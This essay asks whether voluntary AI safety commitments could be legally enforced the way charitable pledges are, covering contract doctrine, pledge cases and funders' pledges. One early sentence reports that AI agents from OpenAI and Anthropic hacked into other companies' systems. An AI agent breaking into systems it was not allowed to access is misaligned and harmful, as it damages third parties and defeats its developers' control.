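# Can voluntary AI safety commitments be made legally enforceable, as charitable pledges are?

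## What have AI developers and their funders promised, and what makes a promise binding?

AI safety commitments are public promises by companies that build advanced artificial intelligence about how they will test, secure, release or limit their systems. Governments have collected some of these promises at summits and signing ceremonies, and companies have published others on their own websites. Nearly everyone calls them voluntary because no law required the companies to make them, but a voluntary promise can still be legally binding. When people voluntarily pledge money to a hospital, for example $50,000, American courts have long enforced some such pledges even though the donor got nothing in return. Could a court enforce an AI developer's safety commitment in the same way?

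The answer matters because promises serve much of the purpose in AI that regulation serves in other industries. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and describes the laboratories' voluntary commitments as both the weakest design of the six and the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems. The risks are no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI and Anthropic had reported by September 2026 that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, some 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

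Developers and funders have made promises about a developer's conduct, promises of money or computing power for safety work, and promises to donors about how a charity will use their gifts. Most of the public argument concerns conduct, but the other two kinds look more like promises courts already deal with. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Elon Musk's dispute with OpenAI concerns a promise to a donor. Musk gave the organization tens of millions of dollars while it was a nonprofit, and later sued, claiming its leaders had promised to keep it a nonprofit working for the public's benefit.

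### Promises about conduct

The first major set of conduct promises dates from July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments with President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous behavior (known as red-teaming), and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone could use to copy a model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-made audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

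The wording left the companies a good deal of room. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than the current frontier, such as GPT-4, so it did not apply to a developer that matched the frontier without passing it. The September version instead measured each company against its own best model. The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), says only that the companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a client note from the law firm Jones Day, calls the commitments non-binding. The companies had accepted some outside oversight, but the Associated Press, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), found no detail on who would audit them or hold them to account.

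President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody undid the companies' voluntary commitments. Washington still relies on self-regulation, so it is hard to name a federal regulation that would have ended the commitments.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included many of the 2023 signers and firms from outside the United States, such as Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai. Wang and colleagues group the Seoul terms under three aims: better risk management, more accountability, and enough openness to outsiders. Under the text that the British government published, each company promised to publish a safety framework stating which risks will trigger which safeguards and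 what level of risk it would regard as intolerable. The most demanding term commits the company not to develop or deploy a model at all if its safeguards cannot keep the risk below that level. Each company sets the level itself, with outside advice where it thinks that appropriate.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, two company safety frameworks, both date from 2023. A company can change its own framework without anyone else's consent, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

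The newest promises date from September 29, 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" being the administration's name for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both signers in 2023, attended but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*. The document is one page long, and its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company undertakes to

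- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that stop the models from hacking into systems;
- empower an internal team to check that the controls work;
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing;
- designate an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

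One sentence in the accord is firmer than anything about duration in the 2023 text. The signers granted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but added that whether or not the law requires it, "each of our companies are committed to doing this" (quoted in webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) observed that it lists no consequences for a company that ignores it.

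The accord had no dates, but the White House announced some on December 3, 2026, after a meeting with the six companies. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. For the board review, the White House said only that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31, even if it received no report for two years.

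### How far companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive check on the 2023 promises. They divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt. One indicator is whether the company has a program to detect insider threats. They searched the 16 signers' own publications up to December 31, 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if they found enough public evidence that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

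The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The July 2023 signers averaged 69.0% and the September 2023 signers 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the early signers' existing business practices. If that is right, a high score may reflect what a company would have done anyway.

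Companies scored lowest on guarding model weights, whether their average is the 17% in the paper's abstract or the 22.9% in its results. The two figures differ because the text lists Palantir among eleven companies with a score of zero, while the table of scores gives it full marks. The next-lowest score was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero on it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government that satisfied the researchers. The highest score, 92.2% for marking AI-made audio and images, overstates the signers' performance because half of them make no such models and passed by default.

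The 53% measures how much the companies could show in public, and the share of promises they actually kept might be higher or lower. A company could score zero on a promise it had kept, because apart from the promise on public reporting, the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and a company has a decent reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

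The 75.6% agreement rate may be the more telling number for a court. Two careful readers using the same criteria disagreed on almost a quarter of the judgments, and the researchers attributed much of this to vague wording and to uneven detail in what companies publish. One commitment has the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A judge would have to decide what would breach that commitment before deciding whether a company had breached it.

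Rost borrows a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Outsiders must be able to observe what the actor does, and a competent body must be able to make the actor justify it and to impose consequences. The 2023 commitments did poorly even on observation. The 2026 accord should do better there, and a board committee that reads auditors' reports may help with justification, although the company hires the auditor and the board is the company's own. The accord adds no consequences, which would have to come from customers, investors, legislators or a court.

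### What turns a promise into a legal duty

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, defines a promise as a showing of intention to act, or not to act, in a specified way, made so that the other person is justified in taking it as a commitment. That person, the promisee, can normally sue if the promise is one that the law enforces. An American court will not enforce a promise merely because the promisor was sincere, made it in public or signed it.

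If an aunt promises her nephew $10,000 toward a delivery van and changes her mind a week later, he has no legal claim to the money, because she promised only a gift. He may have a claim if the facts are slightly different.

If he had agreed to paint her house in return, the aunt would be getting something in exchange for her promise, which lawyers call consideration, and the two would have a contract. Courts ask whether the two sides exchanged one thing for the other, but rarely whether the paint job is worth $10,000.

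Or say she asked for nothing, but knew that he would have to put down a deposit he could not get back, and he paid it because of what she had said. This is reliance, and it opens the way to promissory estoppel: a promise without consideration can bind if the promisor should have expected the other person to act on it, the other person did so, and injustice would follow otherwise. A court may then award the nephew the full sum, or only his lost deposit. (For pledges to charity, section 90(2) of the Restatement removes the need to prove reliance, in states whose courts have adopted it.)

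A trust works differently, because the property has already changed hands. If the aunt gives her sister the $10,000 to hold for the nephew's van, and the sister accepts on those terms, she may not spend it on a holiday, and the nephew can go to court if she does. In a charitable trust, the property serves a public purpose, such as education or the relief of poverty, rather than a particular person.

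Finally, a legislature can create a duty by statute, whatever the parties agreed. If the aunt were a van dealer who advertised free servicing that she never meant to provide, she could face penalties under a consumer-protection statute even if no buyer had a contract claim.

Whichever route applies, the person who sues must have standing, the right to bring that particular claim. The nephew has standing, but a friend who had hoped to borrow the van does not. No one person owns the benefit of a charitable trust, so American law relies mainly on the state attorney general to enforce these trusts. The attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, supervises charities on behalf of the public and can sue when the people in charge misuse charitable property.

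### A sum for a charity, or conduct for the world at large

A charitable pledge fits these rules fairly well. A donor promises a sum of money to a named charity, which knows that it is the promisee and has good reason to sue. Anyone can tell whether the donor has paid. The difficulty is usually consideration, since the donor gets nothing in return, but courts have found ways to enforce pledges anyway.

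A safety commitment is usually a company's promise about its conduct, made to nobody in particular. Customers, employees, investors, governments and the general public can all read a safety framework on a company's website, and each might claim that the company was addressing them, but none holds a signed promise like the pledge card a donor gives a charity. The attorney general's power over charities doesn't help much either, because most AI developers are ordinary companies. OpenAI, which began as a charity, is the important exception.

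The 2026 accord comes closer than its predecessors to having a promisee, because the president signed it too. But the signers wrote about what "we believe" and about the confidence of customers and the public, and in the passages that news agencies quoted, the government gives nothing in return. The text gives little support to the argument that the government held off from regulating the companies in exchange for their promises, since the signers expressly left room for laws. Anyone who sued would also have to deal with the phrase "morally binding", which a company's lawyer would surely quote even though it is Trump's description and not the companies' own. Under the Restatement, people can make a contract without thinking about the law, but a clear sign that they meant their promise to have no legal effect may prevent one.

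The line between promises of money and promises of conduct is less sharp than it first looks. Hiring an outside auditor by December 31 is conduct, but a judge could tell on January 1 whether a company had done it. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power names a quantity, as a donor's pledge does, but the company promised its own resources to its own research, and no outside body was due to receive them. Better drafting could fix vague wording, as the 2026 deadlines partly do, but the lack of a promisee is harder to fix.

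Advocates of enforceable safety commitments can still argue for extending the charitable rules to them. Courts have relaxed the usual requirements for pledges partly because charities serve the public, and advocates can argue that safety does too. The main objection is the size of the obligation. A donor gives up a fixed sum known in advance, whereas a developer that promised at Seoul to stop work on a dangerous model might have to give up a large part of its business, at a threshold it set itself. A court may be slow to find so large an obligation in a document whose signers called it voluntary.

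## When do courts enforce a promise to give to charity?

American judges start from the rule that a promise to make a gift is not a contract. New York's highest court applied this rule in 1848 to pledges for the endowment of Hamilton College. The judges accepted that spreading knowledge was good for the public, but the donors got nothing in return, so the college could not collect.

Since then, courts have mostly enforced charitable pledges, according to a 1992 count of more than 300 cases going back to 1817, which the law professor Drennan (2015) cites in *Charitable Pledges*. Judges have given different reasons for doing so: that the donor got something in exchange, that the charity accepted an offer by starting work, that the donors had made binding promises to one another, or that the charity had relied on the money. A few courts enforce a pledge because it was made to a charity, without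 requiring any of these reasons. The reason a court chooses matters because it determines what the charity has to prove.

### Naming a fund after the donor

In June 1921 Allegheny College, in Pennsylvania, was trying to raise $1,250,000 for its endowment. Mary Yates Johnston, of Jamestown, New York, signed a pledge of $5,000, payable thirty days after her death. On the back she wrote that the gift "shall be known as the Mary Yates Johnston Memorial Fund" and should educate students preparing for the ministry. She paid $1,000 early, in December 1923, and the college set it aside for scholarships. In July 1924 she told the college she was withdrawing her promise. After she died, the college sued her executor for the other $4,000.

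The college won by five votes to two. Chief Judge Cardozo (1927), in *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank of Jamestown*, reasoned that by taking the $1,000 the college had implicitly promised to keep up the memorial and to attach Johnston's name whenever it announced the scholarship. In effect, he wrote, Johnston had told the college that "if you are unwilling to commemorate me, the time to speak is now". She and the college had each given a promise in exchange for the other's, which made a contract. If the college had declared that it would treat the money as an anonymous gift, Johnston could have refused to pay any more. Cardozo thought it enough that people want others to remember them, and did not ask whether a name on a scholarship was worth $5,000.

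Judge Kellogg, dissenting, thought Cardozo was straining to make the pledge "not a gift, but a trade". Johnston had called it a gift and had asked the college for nothing. Kellogg argued that even if she had made an offer, she wanted the college to act, not to promise, and it had not acted when her death ended the offer. Cardozo accepted that the college need not put her name on the memorial until it had collected the whole fund, so the college had given her very little by the time she changed her mind.

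Later writers have mostly agreed with Kellogg's reasoning, if not with his result. Drennan (2016), in *Charitable Naming Rights Transactions*, quotes a writer who reports that Cardozo's analysis has been compared to the misdirection of a card sharp on the New York subway. The underlying rule has lasted, though, and it applies more widely now than in 1927. A donor who bargains for a name on a building has an ordinary contract with the charity, even if the name is worth far less than the donation, and perhaps fewer than 1% of large American gifts are anonymous, by an estimate that Drennan cites.

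A donor who wants something in return for a gift has to bargain for it. In a 1993 North Carolina case, an elderly woman gave a hospital her life savings, expecting it to create a lasting tribute to her grandfather, who had been a surgeon there. She had not made this clear when she gave the money, and the court let the hospital keep the money without creating the tribute.

### Starting the work

If someone offers $100 for the return of a lost dog, the offer becomes a contract when a finder returns the dog. Lawyers call this a unilateral contract because only one side makes a promise. New York's courts came to treat charitable pledges the same way.

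The leading case is *I. and I. Holding Corp. v. Gainsburg* (1938). Gainsburg had pledged $5,000 to Beth Israel Hospital, in New York City, "to aid and assist" it in its humanitarian work. I. and I. Holding, a company that later acquired the pledge, sued for the money. Judge Hubbs, for the majority, read the pledge as an offer to pay if the hospital carried on its work, which the hospital accepted by relying on the pledge and taking on liabilities. Although Gainsburg had not asked for anything in particular, a court could infer a request that the hospital continue its work.

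Gainsburg had tried to get the case dismissed before trial, so Hubbs decided only that the claim could proceed. The company still had to prove that the hospital had acted on the pledge.

Someone who would have returned a lost dog anyway can usually still claim a reward they knew about, but they have at least done what the owner asked. The hospital in *Gainsburg* was already treating patients before the pledge and would presumably have continued without it. Judge Lehman objected on this ground in dissent, arguing that in the earlier cases the charity had promised or done something it would not have done without the donor's inducement. Hubbs conceded that every ground on which courts had upheld pledges was open to criticism "from a legalistic standpoint", but he followed New York's own decisions because they went back so far.

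A donor can withdraw an offer, unlike a completed contract, until the charity acts on it, and under the usual rule the offer lapses if the donor dies before then.

### Donors who promise together

Pledge forms often recite that the donor is promising because others are promising too, as Johnston's and Gainsburg's did. The theory is that each donor's promise is given in exchange for the others'. California's supreme court accepted it in *Christian College v. Hendley* (1874), a dispute over money to build a college under church management. The court reasoned that if several people promise to contribute to something they all want and none can bring about alone, their promises bind each of them to the rest. In 1973, a Florida appeals court counted about eleven states that accepted the theory, including California, Ohio and Pennsylvania.

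But donors normally make their promises to the charity, not to each other. Many never meet, and the first to sign can hardly be bargaining for the promise of a stranger who signs a month later. Courts in Massachusetts (1877), New York (1889) and Delaware (1938) rejected the theory that one donor's charitable pledge is consideration for another's. Gainsburg's form even asked other contributors to give in reliance on his contribution, and Hubbs treated it as beyond question that this was not consideration. The theory fits better where donors have dealt with each other, as rival AI developers would have to if each made its pledge conditional on the others'.

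### Relying on the money

Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce a pledge without finding that the donor struck a bargain. The American Law Institute included the doctrine as section 90 of its first Restatement of Contracts in 1932. The promisee had to show that it had acted, or held back from acting, in a "definite and substantial" way. The institute dropped those words from the second Restatement, completed in 1979. Subsection (1) of the current text, *Restatement (2d) 90 Promise Reasonably Inducing Action or Forbearance*, makes a promise binding if it is one "which the promisor should reasonably expect to induce action or forbearance", it does so, and "injustice can be avoided only by enforcement".

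A charity that has bought land, started a building or borrowed against its pledges can usually meet this test. Some courts have required much less. In 1936 an Illinois appeals court held that a charity only had to have carried on as before, since it might have cut its spending had it known that the donor would not pay. Almost any working charity could meet that standard for almost any pledge.

Maryland's highest court would not go that far. Milton Polinger had pledged $200,000 for 1975 to the United Jewish Appeal Federation of Greater Washington (UJA), which collects donations and passes them on to other charities. He announced the pledge to about thirty men at a meeting on a UJA trip to Jerusalem in the fall of 1974. The organizers had chosen him as a "pacesetter" whose example would lead others to give more. When he died in December 1976, $133,500 was still unpaid, and his estate refused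 to pay it.

UJA won in the lower court and lost on appeal. In *Maryland National Bank v. United Jewish Appeal Federation of Greater Washington, Inc*, Judge Orth (1979) found no definite or substantial action that UJA had taken in reliance on the pledge. UJA normally collected 95% of what donors promised over three years, and it allowed for the missing 5% when it told other charities how much to expect. It had borrowed nothing against Polinger's pledge and had never missed a payment to those charities. Half of the pledge was for an emergency fund, and UJA passed on to that fund only the money it received. UJA's former executive had often mentioned Polinger's generosity when soliciting other donors, but could not name one who had given more because of it.

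UJA's careful budgeting hurt its case. In 1917 the same court had upheld a $500 pledge to a church whose trustees had borrowed $2,000 against that pledge and others. UJA also asked the court to relax the rules because private charity is so valuable. Orth agreed that it was valuable but refused to favor charities "by judicial fiat" and said any change should come from the legislature.

Massachusetts took a similar approach ten years later, in a case about a much less formal promise. During a long illness, a man told his rabbi several times, in front of witnesses, that he would give the synagogue $25,000, but he died without putting it in writing. The synagogue had included the money in its budget and planned to use it to turn a storage room into a library named after him. Chief Justice Liacos (1989), in *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo*, held that the budget entry was not reliance,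 because it only recorded what the synagogue hoped to receive. The library plan did not make the promise enforceable either, because there was no evidence that the naming had led the man to promise the money. Johnston, by contrast, had made the naming a term of her gift.

Both charities ran into the same difficulty. A charity plans on the total that its donors have promised, and can rarely point to a decision that depended on any single promise. The legal scholar Mary Becker noted in 1987 that the reliance test is also circular, because whether a charity relied on a pledge depends partly on what earlier courts decided. Charities raise money year after year and learn what the courts will do, so they rely on pledges in states whose courts enforce them and avoid doing so elsewhere.

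### Section 90(2): a pledge that binds without reliance

In 1965, at a discussion of the draft second Restatement, an audience member proposed that charities should not have to show reliance at all. Robert Braucher, who was presenting the draft, conceded that the reliance courts had found in past cases had a "certain fictitious quality". The institute adopted the proposal as section 90(2), which makes a charitable subscription binding "under Subsection (1) without proof that the promise induced action or forbearance". The section does not require a signed document either.

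Iowa's supreme court adopted the rule while it was still the institute's draft. The case concerned a planned college in Charles City, whose fundraiser had asked Northwestern Bell, a telephone company, for a donation. According to Lexplug's *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell Telephone Co*, a summary of the case for law students, the company's local manager got approval from his superiors and sent a letter in place of the usual pledge card. He wrote that a contribution of $15,000 "will be made", spread over three years. The college used the letter and other pledges as security for credit from a supplier, and the chairman of its trustees, John Salsbury, personally guaranteed the debt. The college collapsed before the first payment was due. Salsbury settled the debts, took over the pledges and sued the telephone company.

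In *Salsbury v. Northwestern Bell Telephone Company*, Justice Harris (1974) upheld the trial court's judgment that the letter bound the company. Salsbury could therefore collect the donation, even though the college no longer existed and the company had received nothing in return. The supplier's credit might have supported a reliance argument, but Harris's opinion did not depend on one. The court thought it more logical to enforce pledges openly on grounds of public policy than to look for a bargain or reliance that might not exist. Two justices dissented without giving reasons.

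Iowa's rule still requires a promise. Quimbee's summary of *Pappas v. Bever*, a case about the same college, describes a printed form on which Philip Bissonnette stated that he "intend[ed]" to give $5,000. He paid $2,000 before he died, and the college's receiver sued his estate for the rest. The court held that the pledge was not binding, in the same year that it enforced the telephone company's letter. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on whether the text says "intend" or "will", which may be a problem for anyone relying on the "intend" in the White House text of 2023.

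Once a charity shows that there was a promise, it has little else to prove. In *P.H.C.C.C., Inc. v. Johnston* (Carter, 1983), the court upheld a judgment for the unpaid balance of another Iowa pledge. The agreement set no payment date, and the court approved a jury instruction that the money was therefore due on demand. There was strong evidence that the charity had relied on the pledge, but it did not need to prove reliance.

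### Why section 90(2) has not settled the matter

The new rule in section 90(2) makes a pledge binding "under Subsection (1)", which still includes the words about injustice. A charity that does not have to prove reliance may therefore still have to persuade a judge that refusing to enforce the pledge would be unjust, and the most obvious way to do that is to show reliance.

According to Abely (2022), in *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions*, the institute's official comments on the section add to the confusion. In comment b, the drafters listed the promisee's reliance among the factors that bear on injustice, and added that it "need not be of substantial character in charitable subscription cases". In comment f, they wrote that where a charity's claim rests on reliance, "a probability of reliance is enough". Their example is a donor who promises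 a university $100,000 in five annual installments and dies after paying two. The promise binds the estate because the university relied on it in continuing its fundraising campaign. The drafters gave no example of a charity that wins without any reliance.

A more recent case depended on this gap. The grocery chain Bashas' had promised a hospital foundation in Arizona $250,000, in ten yearly payments of $25,000, toward the expansion of a medical campus and a new neuroscience institute. It paid $40,000 and went bankrupt. The foundation argued that it had relied on the pledge to build a tower. In 2011 the bankruptcy judge did not believe this, since the tower already stood and Bashas' had paid only a fraction of the money. On appeal in 2012, the federal district court accepted that section 90(2) removes the requirement of reliance, but held that the foundation still had to show injustice. The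 foundation had failed to do so, because non-payment did not threaten its existence, it had signed no contracts on the strength of the pledge, and there was no evidence that other donors had given because of Bashas'. To decide whether there was injustice, the court therefore asked much the same questions that Orth had asked about reliance. In the synagogue's case, Liacos had similarly written that even if section 90 applied, he saw no injustice in refusing to enforce an oral promise against a dead man's estate when there was no consideration or reliance.

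Abely suggests that these mixed signals are one reason why so few states have adopted the rule, and recommends that the institute rewrite section 90 so that a charitable pledge always meets the injustice test. This would fix the problem in the Arizona case. The explanation for the slow uptake is harder to establish because, as Abely acknowledges, no court has expressly given the conflict as its reason for rejecting section 90(2). When Maryland's judges considered the rule again in *Arrowsmith v. Mercantile-Safe Deposit & Trust Co.* (1988), they clearly understood it as abolishing the need for reliance, and declined to follow it.

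According to Abely, only Iowa and New Jersey have adopted the rule without qualification, and the New Jersey authority is a 1989 trial court decision. The judge in that case acknowledged that charities do not actually rely on any particular pledge when making plans, and said that courts enforce pledges because they think doing so is good for society.

| State | Can a pledge bind without an exchange or reliance? | Main decisions |
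|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Yes | *Salsbury* (1974), *P.H.C.C.C.* (1983) |
| New Jersey | Yes, according to a trial court | *Jewish Federation v. Barondess* (1989) |
| New York | No, but courts have found an exchange or reliance readily | *Allegheny College* (1927), *Gainsburg* (1938) |
| Maryland | No | *Maryland National Bank* (1979), *Arrowsmith* (1988) |
| Massachusetts | No | *DeLeo* (1989), *King v. Boston University* (1995) |
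| Florida | No; the charity must show actual and substantial reliance | *Mount Sinai Hospital v. Jordan* (1974) |
| California | No | *Buchtel College* (1906), *USC v. Bryson* (1929) |
| Delaware | No, on the older cases | *American University v. Todd* (1938), *Danby* (1954) |

### California and Delaware

Many leading American AI developers are Delaware corporations headquartered in California. Incorporation in Delaware does not by itself make Delaware law govern a company's pledge. If a San Francisco company promised money to a charity in Berkeley, a court would normally apply California law unless the two had agreed otherwise.

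To enforce a pledge in California, a charity needs either consideration or reliance that would leave it worse off if the pledge were broken, according to *Enforceability of Charitable Pledges* (Park, 2015), a note for the law firm Holland & Knight. Neither is especially hard to find. In a 1906 case about Buchtel College, a California court accepted as consideration a charity's unconditional promise to name a building or a scholarship fund after the donor. A 1929 case about the University of Southern California concerned reliance, where the donor knows, or should know, that the charity will take on large costs because of the pledge, such as hiring contractors. An 1874 decision dealt with donors who promise together, but a charity would be taking a risk if it relied on that decision alone.

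A committee of the State Bar of California proposed a law in 2009 to clarify when pledges bind. It would have made any written pledge to a charity enforceable, with or without consideration, but the legislature never enacted it.

Delaware's rule comes mainly from *Danby v. Osteopathic Hospital Association* (1954). The court held that a "bare promise to a charity is at first revocable" and stays revocable until the charity has relied on it and put itself into a legal position that it cannot leave without substantial injury. A construction contract would presumably qualify, but a line in a budget probably would not. The decision predates the finished section 90(2) by a quarter of a century, and Abely reports no Delaware court that has adopted the newer rule. A Delaware judge could still adopt it, but a charity that counted on that would be taking a risk.

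### Do donors know that a pledge binds them?

One argument for favoring charities is that they do work that the government would otherwise have to do, or that nobody would do, as the contracts scholar Charles Knapp wrote in 1981. They also take on debts and contracts because they expect most donors to pay. Abely adds that if a charity can make a pledge secure only by acting on it, it has a reason to spend quickly, whereas a binding pledge lets it save and plan. A binding pledge also lets the charity take a position that the donor dislikes without losing the promised money.

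Enforcing a pledge can leave less money for the donor's other creditors. In 1943 a Kentucky court asked why a charity that had lost nothing should rank as a creditor of a donor who died insolvent, and take a share of what little was left. The same question arises whenever a company that has made a pledge goes bankrupt, as Bashas' did.

Drennan objects that charities are not candid with donors about whether pledges are binding. He examined charities' standard pledge forms and found that about 95% did not clearly state whether the pledge was legally binding, and 85% gave no clue. He imagines a donor who signs such a form, makes the first payment, and then learns that the charity's officials have been living extravagantly at its expense, or that the inner-city school she meant to support has moved to a wealthy suburb. He argues that most American courts would make her pay the rest. The charity's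 board may even have a duty to sue her. He blames the courts as well as the fundraisers, since a charity has little reason to alarm donors by stating that a pledge is binding when judges will probably enforce it anyway.

The 95% figure describes the forms, and some donors may have understood more than the forms disclosed. Drennan's statement that courts "almost always" enforce pledges is fair for the cases overall, despite contrary decisions in Maryland, Massachusetts and Arizona. Still, it is hard to defend a system in which a donor learns from a lawsuit that a promise was legally binding. Charities could easily avoid this problem by stating whether a pledge is binding. The Giving Pledge, through which some 137 billionaires had promised by 2015 to give away at least half of their wealth, describes itself as "a moral commitment to give, not a legal contract".

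Drennan would enforce a pledge if it is enforceable under the ordinary rules of contract and promissory estoppel, or if there is clear and convincing evidence that the donor meant to be legally bound. Most AI safety commitments would have difficulty meeting the intention test, so they would have to qualify under the ordinary rules.

English law has long been close to this position, and it gives donors a simple way to show that they mean to be bound. In *Re Hudson* (1885), a man had promised £20,000 to a fund for paying off the debts of Congregational chapels, in five yearly installments of £4,000. He died after paying three. The fund's committee had taken on commitments expecting the rest, but the court held that his estate owed nothing, because he had received no consideration and the committee had acted at its own risk. The Supreme Court of Canada refused a similar claim over an unpaid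 $5,000 subscription to a college in *Governors of Dalhousie College v. Estate of Arthur Boutilier* (1934), and Drennan quotes the court's verdict that the American decisions were "unsound in principle". An English donor who wants to make a binding promise signs a deed, a document that makes clear it is a deed and is signed in front of a witness. A promise in a deed needs no consideration or proof of reliance, and a donor who has signed one cannot easily claim to have thought it was only a statement of good intentions.

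## Can funders be held to pledges of money for AI safety?

Pledges of money are the AI promises most like those in the charity cases, so the same tests apply. The pledge must promise a reasonably definite amount to a particular charity and, in most states, there must also be an exchange or reliance on the promise. The largest AI-related pledges do poorly on these tests.

| Pledge | Named recipient? | Definite amount? | In what form? | Reliance? |
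|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders: 80% of their shares (2026) | No | A fraction, with no date | Essay and securities filing, which calls it revocable | Only general preparations by charities |
| Giving Pledge: at least half of a fortune | No | A minimum fraction, in life or by will | Public pledge that disclaims legal force | Unlikely |
| OpenAI Foundation: $25 billion (2025) | No, only two fields of work | Yes, with no date | Announcement | None apparent |
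| OpenAI's first funders: $1 billion (2015) | Yes, OpenAI | A joint total, not a sum for each donor | OpenAI's own announcement | Plausible |
| Anthropic: $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits (2026) | Yes, a fund at the San Francisco Foundation | Yes, through 2027 | Announcement | Possible as grants go out |
| FTX Future Fund: grants unpaid in 2022 | Yes | Yes | Often a grant agreement | Yes, in many cases |

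### The Anthropic founders' 80%

In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the company's six other co-founders were pledging to give away 80% of their wealth. Anthropic repeated the pledge in October in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In the S-1, the pledge covers 80% of the founders' "personal equity in Anthropic" and is for "philanthropic causes", which need not include AI safety. The pledged equity was worth about $112 billion at the November offering price of $83 a share.

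*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's S-1 also describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The pledges are therefore probably unenforceable even in Iowa, whose lenient rule still requires a promise. Amodei can hardly disown the description, since a chief executive has to sign the company's S-1. Anthropic had good reason to be careful, because investors can sue over misleading statements in the document.

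A charity that argued the January essay was a binding promise, which the founders could not weaken nine months later, would still have to explain why the promise was made to it and not to some other charity. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the timing and recipients remain undecided, and that the money could go through private foundations or other vehicles. A state attorney general could not easily step in either, because the founders have not yet handed over the property.

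Some charities are already preparing for money from AI. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, found investment this year to expand its supply of the mobile phones recipients need to get the transfers. But the charities described in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) expect a general boom in giving and are not counting on immediate money. Maryland's judges found no reliance even when a charity had budgeted for a specific man's pledge, so they would be unlikely to find it here.

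Anthropic's employees are probably more tightly bound by their pledges than its founders are. About half of them take part in a program in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. An employee who pledges shares to get the match has made something like an ordinary bargain, although whether the employee could back out would depend on the program's terms. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock.

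Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a new Public Benefit Fund. It explains in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that the fund is a limited liability company it wholly owns, not a tax-exempt charity, so that it can switch between forms of giving. This structure means that the shares have not really left Anthropic. The company has announced no timetable for distributing them, and its creditors could probably reach its interest in the fund if it failed.

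Anthropic's much smaller pledge of $50 million to a fund at the San Francisco Foundation looks far more like the pledges in the old cases, because it has a recipient, a sum and an end date. The foundation could strengthen its claim under California law by relying on the pledge, which it would do if it promised grants to local nonprofits because it expected the money.

### How many people keep the Giving Pledge

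The Giving Pledge, begun in 2010, is a promise by billionaires to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Because it is explicitly not legally binding, a charity that sued to enforce it would lose, but it is useful evidence of what very rich people do when only their reputation holds them to a promise.

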